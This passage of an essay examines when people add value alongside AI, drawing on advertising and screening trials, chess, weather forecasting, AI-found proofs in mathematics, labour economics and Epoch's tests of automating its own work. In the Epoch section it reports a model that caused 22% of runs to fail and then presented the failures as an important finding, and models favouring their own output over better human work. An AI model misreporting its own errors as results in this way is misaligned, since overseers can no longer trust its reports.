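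The teams made 11,024 advertisements. People working with AI each produced 50% more than people working with another person. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.13 points lower. The human-AI teams' advertisements were also more alike. About 2,000 of the advertisements then ran on X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Better text brought more clicks and better images lowered the cost per click, so the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

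Part of the difference was in how people treated their partners. Those working with AI sent more messages about the task and fewer social ones, and left 58% of the text work to their partner, compared with 50% in the human teams. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those working with AI guessed correctly, and these participants delegated more than those who guessed wrong.

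The 50% figure is per person. A team of one person and one AI agent had half as many people as a human team but made about three quarters as many advertisements. The experiment therefore tests the effect of replacing the second person with GPT-4o. Ju and Aral point out that nobody worked alone, so they cannot measure augmentation. No AI worked alone either, so the experiment cannot show whether the remaining person was necessary.

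### What medical studies can prove

Sweden's trial of AI in breast cancer screening is among the most rigorous studies of people working with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, as is standard. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and helped them spot cancers.

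Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports one. The trial showed that AI support is not more than 20% worse on this measure, which was its aim. An earlier analysis found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

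The trial shows that radiologists can do much less of the reading without any loss of accuracy. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists are needed at all, and it is no evidence of synergy. There are good reasons not to try AI alone on tens of thousands of women without other evidence first.

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO has the opposite gap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the system, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives the results for 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO got 83% right, while physicians got 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches.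 On emergency cases, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI. The physicians were generalists, and Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that they worked individually on cases that would normally go to specialists or teams. A gap of 47 points is still very large. But the study had no physicians working with MAI-DxO, so it measured H and A but not T. Textbooks and searches helped the physicians, so MAI-DxO might well have helped them more. It is unknown whether a physician would have helped MAI-DxO. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

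In a smaller trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, physicians had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish screening trial | Yes | No | Yes | Augmentation |
| MAI-DxO | Yes | Yes | No | Which side is better alone |
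| GPT-4 trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Augmentation and synergy |
| Zöller and colleagues | Yes | Yes | By formula | Augmentation and synergy |
| Ju and Aral | In pairs | No | Yes | The effect of replacing one person |

Researchers can get all three scores from the same people. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one of them, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel. This design is cheap to run, but people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

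### Whether better teamwork would bring synergy

In Zöller and colleagues' study, which included GPT-4 among other models, physicians improved GPT-4's diagnoses. But in the trial where physicians used GPT-4 themselves, they scored 16 points below the model alone. The cases and scoring were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that physicians can know things GPT-4 doesn't and still lose the benefit of that knowledge when they work with it directly.

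Malone draws a similar lesson from the 2024 review. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, he argues that organisations need to redesign how people and AI work together rather than give up on collaboration. He has a fair case, because in more than 95% of the systems in that review, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance. The review also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where working together might matter most.

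Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie if the first disagrees with the AI. They worked out what the tree would have decided in ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than people who decided after seeing the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

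The tree did better overall because it gave more influence to the AI, which was right in 77% of cases. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. But the tree was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Where people with AI advice had done worse than the AI alone, the tree reduced the gap.

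Berger and colleagues also give formulas for the accuracy of each procedure, which show how much better teamwork could achieve. Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI on questions with two possible answers, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. Let h be how often a person who is wrong accepts the AI's correct advice, and f how often a person who is right accepts its incorrect advice. Then

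accuracy with AI advice = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah

accuracy of the tree = pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The table applies these formulas to people who are right 70% of the time. The second column uses the rates the researchers observed, h = 0.34 and f = 0.20. The last column assumes that people always know when to switch, so h = 1 and f = 0.

| AI alone | Person with AI advice | Tree | Perfect judgement about the advice |
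|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 88.0% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 82.6% | 94.0% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 97.0% |
| 99% | 80.0% | 90.6% | 99.7% |

The second column reproduces the main pattern in both meta-analyses. AI advice always helps the person, but once the AI is clearly better, the pair does worse than the AI alone. This happens even if people keep the same habits while the AI improves. In practice, they would probably rely more on an AI they knew to be 99% accurate, which would raise the figures in the bottom row.

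When the AI is right 80% of the time, poor teamwork is a good explanation for the lack of synergy. The human-AI pair scores almost 5 percentage points lower than the AI alone, while the tree adds 2.6 points and perfect judgement about when to overrule the AI would add 14. The tree stops helping when the AI's accuracy passes about 84%, or about 94% if the people are right 80% of the time. Both limits would be lower in practice, because people tend to find the AI's wrong answers convincing or to struggle with the same cases as the AI. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even perfect judgement would add only 0.7 points.

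## Fields in which machines overtook people

Jan Kulveit and others argue in *Cyborg Periods* (2023) that most fields pass through three stages as AI improves. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, the two have different strengths, and people working with AI outperform either one alone. In the AI period, what people add is "negligible to negative". The cyborg period is Licklider's interim, with a separate start and end for each field. The essay allows that some fields may never reach the AI period and others may jump straight to it.

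The discussion below the essay adds a way to tell which period a field is in, based on how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, it is best to spend it all on people, and in the AI period, all on AI. In the cyborg period, it is best to spend it on both, and this would remain true if the price of either changed tenfold. The test covers who should supply the answers but not who sets the aims. As the discussion acknowledges, people who tell a well-behaved AI what they want are valuable even in the AI period, and it is unclear where to count them.

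### What sets the length of a cyborg period

The condition for combining two forecasts gives a rough idea of how long the cyborg period lasts. A mix of a person's estimate and an AI's can beat both only if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is smaller than both σA/σH and σH/σA, where σA and σH are the spreads of the AI's and the person's errors. If σH is 10 and ρ is 0.3, the period starts when σA falls to about 33 and ends when it reaches 3, so the AI's error has to shrink by a factor of 1/ρ², or about 11.

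| Correlation of errors | AI's error at the start and end | Length if the error halves every two years | Length if it halves every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33 to 3 | 6.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 20 to 5 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 14 to 7 | 2.1 years | 6 months |

The length of the period depends on how much the two sides' errors differ and how fast the AI improves. The figures favor the partnership because they assume that someone always weights each side correctly, and they ignore competition from other machines. In the first row, a second AI of the kind described earlier becomes a better partner than the person once the error falls to about 7, which shortens the period from 6.9 years to about 4.5. The period can end even sooner if the person's small improvement isn't worth the salary.

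People can remain useful alongside a machine for longer when they have information that no sensor records, or when the work keeps changing so that the machine's experience goes out of date. Chess offers neither advantage, because both players see the whole board and the rules stay the same.

### Chess

Freestyle chess lets players use any computer help during a game. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won the first one, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The former world champion Garry Kasparov made the result famous and concluded that a weak player with a good way of using a machine could beat a strong computer. People still cite the result as evidence that a person with a computer beats a computer alone.

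Even at the time, the advantage was less clear than the story suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances from these events with 849 performances by engines (chess programs) playing alone in the same years. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to measure how often players chose the move it rated best and how much their other moves weakened their positions. He excluded positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

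The freestyle teams did far better than the engines on the first measure, with 85 of the top 100 performances, but slightly worse on the size of their errors. Error size is the more informative measure, because picking the second-best of two nearly equal moves loses almost nothing. But the engines that did best on it played in a series of matches with longer thinking times than the freestyle players had. The teams and the engines were probably close in strength, with some real contribution from the humans. Regan's comparison is also indirect, since it grades moves and doesn't count wins of one side over the other.

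Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a continuing test. Players have days or weeks for each move and may use engines freely. The game used to produce clear winners. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a veteran player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. The veteran won the North American Invitational with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996, when computers were available but players still relied mainly on printed sources.

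At the top level today, most games are draws. The Spectator explains that better players make fewer mistakes and chess engines make fewer still, so organisers of engine tournaments start games from lopsided positions to get some decisive results. The person's skill also matters much less than it did. The blog 200 Open Games (2023), whose writer gave up serious correspondence chess in 2006, describes a game between the writer and a weak player, rated 1200, both using Stockfish. If the opening is sound and the weak player follows the engine, the writer has "virtually no chance" of winning.

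Some correspondence chess players still think they contribute. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes people and engines researching openings together. Players look for errors in published opening books to lure opponents into them, and they choose which engines to trust and which lines to examine for longer. These contributions could be real but still replaceable. Sanctions had cut Russian players off from high-performance computers, and they finished near the bottom of a recent Correspondence Chess Olympiad, which suggests that computing power now matters a great deal. One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* guesses that spending $1 million on computing would improve a team more than its human member does.

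The claim that human-engine teams still beat engines is therefore out of date, though the evidence against it is less clear than people assume. A reader in the same discussion looked for proof that people are obsolete in chess and struggled to find any. The main source on the other side was a 2016 interview. A person can always copy the engine's moves, so a sensible team need not be worse than its engine, and frequent draws could hide a small advantage. Settling the matter would take a long match, on equal hardware, between an expert with an engine and a novice who only plays the same engine's moves. Until someone runs one, the reasonable conclusion is that the expert adds very little, and nobody has shown that the expert adds anything.

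### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, a person usually edits the computer's forecast, and the next day's weather shows whether the edit helped. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, David Novak and colleagues (2014) made this comparison using records from the American national forecasting centre. Over about two decades, the centre's forecasters beat two American computer models by 20% to 40% at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They beat the stronger European model by 5% to 15%.

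The gain from human forecasters varied with what they were forecasting. For rainfall of three inches or more in a day, they helped most at short range. For maximum temperatures several days ahead, they improved on an American model's forecasts after standard statistical correction, and the improvement had grown over the previous five years. They usually helped a lot when they changed the corrected forecast by 8°F or more, which means they tended to make big changes when it was badly wrong.

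But the forecasters could not beat the best automatic method for either rain or maximum temperature. This method runs a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, then uses past errors to correct the results and adds local detail. The forecasters passed the removal test when compared with a raw model, but failed the replacement test when compared with a well-corrected group of model runs. By 2014, statistical methods could also make some of the improvements that forecasters made to a raw model.

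AI weather models have since raised the standard again. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. The comparison didn't include human forecasters, so it doesn't measure what they would have added. They would most plausibly help with extreme events. GraphCast was trained to minimise average squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts when the outcome is uncertain, so it can understate a violent storm. Someone also has to decide when a forecast justifies telling a city to evacuate, which depends partly on how the city weighs a false alarm against a missed storm.

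### Mathematics in 2026

The change came much faster in mathematics. In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that seemed to favour "a more human path" to understanding how fluids swirl. Three months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents wrote the proof, but people contributed to almost all the work around it.

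According to OpenAI, its staff set their new model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two. Proving either that fluid motion always stays smooth or that it can break down would settle the official Navier–Stokes problem, so they gave the different versions to separate groups of agents. They also set easier problems, including one in which about 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), can break down with no outside force. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

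The choice to concentrate on Navier–Stokes clearly steered the work, but it is unclear whether a person was needed to make it. Codex collected and passed on the agents' ideas, and a program could have moved agents towards whichever problem looked most promising. OpenAI doesn't report a run without its staff's interventions, so nobody knows whether the agents would have taken longer or failed without them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars", which makes a second run for comparison unlikely.

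Other people had developed the method years earlier. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. While most specialists were using computers to simulate a fluid on the verge of breaking down, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked by hand, stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers so that the total breaks down. Tao (2026) explains that the slow, large-scale motion in this construction amplifies the fine-scale motion until the fine-scale motion takes over, and then the next layer can begin. The construction needed an outside force to keep the fluid on course. This force was smooth in every layer but became ragged when the layers were added together, so it did not meet the prize problem's requirement for a smooth force.

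Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on the same difficulty with help from several companies' models. They announced their results hours before OpenAI did. They had obtained a smooth force for the Euler equations and two related problems, but not yet for Navier–Stokes.

| | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof |
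|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Staff, prompted by rumours | The two mathematicians |
| Underlying strategy | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
| Finding the proof | About 10,000 agents, redirected by staff | Language models, directed by the two mathematicians |
| Checking each step | Lean | Lean |
| Time | 88 hours | About a year, most of it slow |

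The last row makes people look slower than they were. The two teams proved different things, and OpenAI had a stronger model and far more computing power. Buckmaster and Alpöge also made most of their progress in a few weeks of August, as the models improved. Still, OpenAI's agents took about two days to solve the Euler problem with no outside force, which is a stronger result than the pair's. The late part of a cyborg period might look like this, with people still choosing the direction but proofs following much sooner.

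People contributed more visibly after the proof existed. Quanta Magazine points out that, even after a Lean check, someone must confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about. Someone must also make sense of the proof. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read", and according to Scientific American, he and Alpöge went through it step by step to rewrite it for other researchers. They had not finished when they released it.

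By November the gap between proving and understanding had widened. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof that the Euler equations break down without an outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same result for Navier–Stokes had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. Alpöge had also used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers and related patterns. That proof was enormous and existed only in Lean, and mathematicians were trying to work out its strategy from the code.

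### Whether understanding is the product

How much people contribute here depends on what mathematics is for. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize, who accept that AI can solve major open problems. They regard solving problems as a tool for reaching understanding and a stand-in for measuring it, according to the summary in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. A solution used to show that someone had found a new idea, which others would then simplify until students could learn it. Mathematics could keep producing true-or-false verdicts without anyone finding, simplifying or learning new ideas. Tao had warned in a post of 3 September, reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), that a company could solve the problem in private with enormous computing power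 and add almost nothing to mathematics.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the goal but predicts that the objections "will not age well". Mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a proof. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof too.

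Both sides therefore expect people to do the interpreting. If the aim is for people to understand mathematics, people are necessary, as an audience is necessary to a concert, but that doesn't make them the best at explaining it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that the profession should turn towards judgement, vision, communication and looking after a shared culture, since language models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. They make a good case that these activities are worth doing. But AI could come to explain proofs better than people can, and some of the work they propose, such as repairing and formalising older papers, looks well suited to machines.

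### What the fight over credit was about

Lean had verified both the Navier–Stokes proof and the rival Euler proofs, so the dispute that followed was about who had contributed what. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's models had learned from the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force.

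If such data did help, the people who typed it contributed without knowing it. Testing whether their conversations were needed would mean retraining the model without them and seeing whether it still found the proof, which nobody outside the company can do. In Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI and science, the mathematician Olga Holtz says that a Lean check cannot settle who deserves the credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, credited neither team and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

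Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that in such cases people get credit only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, even if they did all the work by hand. That might be choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the result. This rule turns the replacement test into a system of rewards. It measures well what a field still needs from people, but it is harsh as a measure of past achievement, because the same paper would deserve less credit each time the tools improved. Martínez-Zoroa's method keeps its full credit when judged against the tools of 2021, but might not when judged against those of late 2026.

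Of the items on Guo's list, responsibility is the least likely to disappear as the tools improve. An earlier proof about distances between points in the plane listed OpenAI as its only author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to singling out the staff who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because the whole company had made it possible. Most publishers refuse to list AI systems as authors because the systems cannot take responsibility for a paper. A company can take responsibility, even for a result that no individual in the company discovered.

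### When the computer can check the answer

AI left the volunteers who used decomp.dev with less to do than mathematicians, who can still work on an explanation after the machine finishes. The volunteers rebuilt the source code of commercial video games from the finished product, a practice called decompilation, and a single game could take a team years. In October 2026 the site announced that it was closing, and 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. Hobbyists can still rebuild games, and much faster with AI, but they lost the reason to do it together, because outside a competition a shared project is much less appealing when one person with an AI agent can finish it.

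All four fields have a clear test of success. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a forecast can be checked against the weather, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a rebuilt game either matches the original or doesn't. Developers can use these tests to train AI systems on huge numbers of attempts, and users can run thousands of agents and keep the one answer that passes. The tests also replace some of the checking that people would otherwise do.

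How quickly and easily a result can be tested seems to matter as much as how clear the test is. A chess engine can play millions of games against itself, and Lean can check a proof in hours. The atmosphere produces one outcome per day, and violent storms are rare, so a forecasting system has few chances to learn from the worst ones. This may partly explain why forecasters kept improving on raw models for decades, while the cyborg period in parts of mathematics may last only a few years.

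Most work has no such test. A school may wait ten years to learn whether its new curriculum is better, and parents will disagree about what "better" means. AI is weaker on this kind of open-ended work, so people may keep contributing to it for much longer than they did in chess. But without a test, it is also hard to tell when the cyborg period has ended. Correspondence chess players could see that more and more games were ending in draws, and stop playing. A head teacher would have no comparable sign that their changes to an AI's plans had stopped improving them, and might keep making changes for years.

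## Speed, cost and the human share of the work as AI scales

People can lose a role even while they still improve the results, because they take too long or cost too much. This risk grows as the machines around them get faster.

### One slow step

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect, because the part that nobody speeds up soon takes nearly all the time. Let p be the share of a project's time that people take, and suppose that machines come to do the rest s times faster. Then

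overall speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

The table applies this to a 100-day project in which people's work takes 10 days. The last column shows how many times faster the project would become if machines also did the people's part, at the same speed as the rest.

| Speed of the machines | Length of the project | Overall speed-up | People's share of the time | Further speed-up from replacing them |
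|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 days | None | 10% | None |
| 10 times faster | 19 days | 5.3 times | 53% | 1.9 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 days | 9.2 times | 92% | 10.9 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 10.1 days | 9.9 times | 99% | 101 times |

The people work just as fast in the last row as in the first. As long as they keep their part, the project can never become more than 10 times faster than it was, so the gain from replacing these people grows as the machines get faster. Headline figures for AI's speed often leave out the human share of the work. Margondai and colleagues discuss the popular claim that models finish professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people. They note that it includes only the time and money spent running the model, and not the work of specifying the task, checking the result and putting it to use.

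Whether an employer should replace the people depends on what their 10 days achieve. Suppose they spend the time reviewing, and this raises the chance that the project works from 90% to 95%. They pass the removal test. But in the 10.9 days that one reviewed project takes, the AI could finish about 12 projects without review, and about 11 of those would work. If failures do little harm and are easy to spot, a company would do better without the reviewers. But a town that needs only one bridge would be willing to wait 10 days to halve the risk of a collapse.

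As a rough rule, it is worth keeping a reviewer if

fall in the risk of failure × cost of a failure > reviewer's pay + days of delay × cost of each day

Suppose a reviewer cuts the risk of a $100,000 failure by 5 percentage points, which is worth $5,000. If the reviewer costs $3,000 and causes 10 days of delay at $100 a day, the total cost is $4,000 and the reviewer is worth keeping. If a faster competitor appears and each day of delay now costs $300, the total rises to $6,000 and the reviewer is no longer worth keeping, even though they still reduce the risk by the same amount.

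Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster machines usually take on bigger problems. If people spend 10 days deciding what to build, and the machines spend 90 days building something 100 times larger, people still take 10% of the time. This is encouraging for people who set aims, since a more ambitious aim doesn't necessarily take longer to choose, but people who check the work have more to check when the machines produce more.

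### Counting the hours

The growing volume of AI work could also shrink the human share. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. They estimate that AI's labour grows roughly 25-fold a year, based on a 2.5-fold annual increase in the computing power available to run models and a tenfold increase in how efficiently models use it. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow this growth, but even a much lower rate would soon leave people with a small share of the work.

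The human share of the work can shrink without anyone losing a job. Suppose people and AI do equal amounts of work today, and AI's amount grows tenfold each year while the human amount stays the same. People would do 9% of the work after one year (1 part in 11) and 1% after two (1 part in 101). If AI's amount grew 25-fold each year, the figures would be 4% and 0.2%.

The human share of the work has already shrunk at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, leaving people with 14% of the combined hours. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

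Shares like these are a poor measure of importance. When code becomes cheap, people ask for code that they would never have paid an engineer to write, so the extra code is worth less than the code before it. A few hours can also matter much more than the rest. The 10,000 agents that worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem put in 880,000 hours. Ten staff members working the whole time would have supplied 0.1% of the hours, but staff chose the problem and moved agents between its versions. The share would have been the same if they had only watched. The value of the human hours depends on how much would be lost without them and what it would cost to replace them with machine work. Economists disagree about that value.

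### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The same reasoning can apply to people and AI. Suppose an AI agent can draft 100 letters or settle 10 complaints in an hour, while a person can draft one letter or settle one complaint. For each complaint the AI settles, it drafts 10 fewer letters, while a person who settles one drafts only one fewer. If the person settles a complaint, the AI can use the time it saves to draft 10 more letters, so the two together do more than the AI could alone.

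The person contributes here despite being worse at both jobs, but an hour of their work saves only six minutes of the AI's. That hour is worth at most $5 if the AI costs $50 an hour, and at most 10 cents if the AI costs $1 an hour. The employer could easily lose more than 10 cents by explaining the complaint and waiting for the answer.

The argument therefore assumes that AI time stays scarce and expensive. The economics writer Noah Smith, who made the case in 2024, reasons that computing power is limited and the most valuable uses would bid up its price. That could happen, but even then the argument shows only that people can do something useful, not that it will pay enough to live on.

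### Weak links

A more hopeful reply is that people could become more valuable as AI grows, if they do a step that the rest of the work depends on. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calling such steps "weak links". For example, a restaurant with a hundred times more ingredients but the same cook doesn't serve a hundred times more dinners.

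A simple version uses almost the same formula as Amdahl's law. Let H be the amount of human work and M the amount of machine work, both starting at 1, and let a be the share of income that goes to people at the start. Then

output = 1 / (a/H + (1 − a)/M)

If a is 10% and machine work grows a hundredfold, output grows 9.2 times, and in a competitive market people's share of income rises from 10% to 92%. In the 100-day project, the same 92% reflected how much people held up the work. Here it benefits them, because everyone will pay for the step that holds up the work.

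This depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In the formula above it is 0.5, meaning replacement is difficult. The table compares that case with an elasticity of 2, where replacement is easy. In both cases, people start with 10% of income and machine work grows a hundredfold.

| Elasticity | Growth in output | People's share of income | Growth in hourly pay |
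|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2 times | 92% | 84 times |
| 2 | 83 times | 1.1% | 9.1 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity below 1 and fit their model to American economic history. They find that automation speeds up growth only gradually, because the tasks left to people limit total output even when machines do most tasks. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

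The weak-link argument depends on machines being unable to do the scarce step. But an 84-fold pay rise would be a huge reward for anyone who builds a machine that can do it, so that pay might not last unless something other than a lack of effort or money has prevented automation.

### When machines can do every necessary step

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, works out what happens if nothing keeps them out. *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then becomes proportional to

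computing power + the computing power it would take to reproduce people's work

In Restrepo's model economy, wages settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same job. Wages don't have to fall to zero, but people's share of total income falls toward zero because computing power keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't. If one unit of computing power could reproduce all human work, and the economy went from one unit to 10 and then 100, people's share would fall from 50% to 9% and then 1%. These figures match those in the volume argument, so in this economy the share of volume does measure economic importance.

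Restrepo and the weak-link economists disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their models could both be right at different stages of automation. People can earn a large share of income while they do at least one necessary step that machines can't. Once machines can do every necessary step, that share shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo's assumption fails for work that people want a human to do, such as hearing confession. Such work could employ many people, but it wouldn't keep humans at the locus of intelligence, because scientific and technical problem-solving could continue without it.

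### Where people were the scarce step in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff. The first round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work.

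The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A person who knew what the experiment was for would probably have noticed the mistake.

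Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and again no model met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work. This preference counts against replacing the human reviewer with another copy of the model.

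With an average score of 82%, people may still have more than 18% of the work left, because someone has to read the whole draft to find the errors and the remaining criteria may be the hardest. This remaining work is a weak link of the kind that Jones and Tonetti describe, but it can disappear suddenly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in about a month.

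Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that deciding what to do is another scarce step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

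People who knew more about the subject got better results, even if they weren't programmers. An accountant who had never used Python could still count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a script had to enforce and catching a case it mishandled.

| Rated expertise | Sessions with verified success | Verified success after running into trouble | Claude's actions per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
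| Novice | 15% | 4% | About 5 |
| Expert | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) | 15% | About 12 |

The last column fits Gustafson's point, since one instruction from an expert sets off more than twice as much work. But most of the improvement in success came between the novice and intermediate levels. Working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as deep expertise, and it is much more common.

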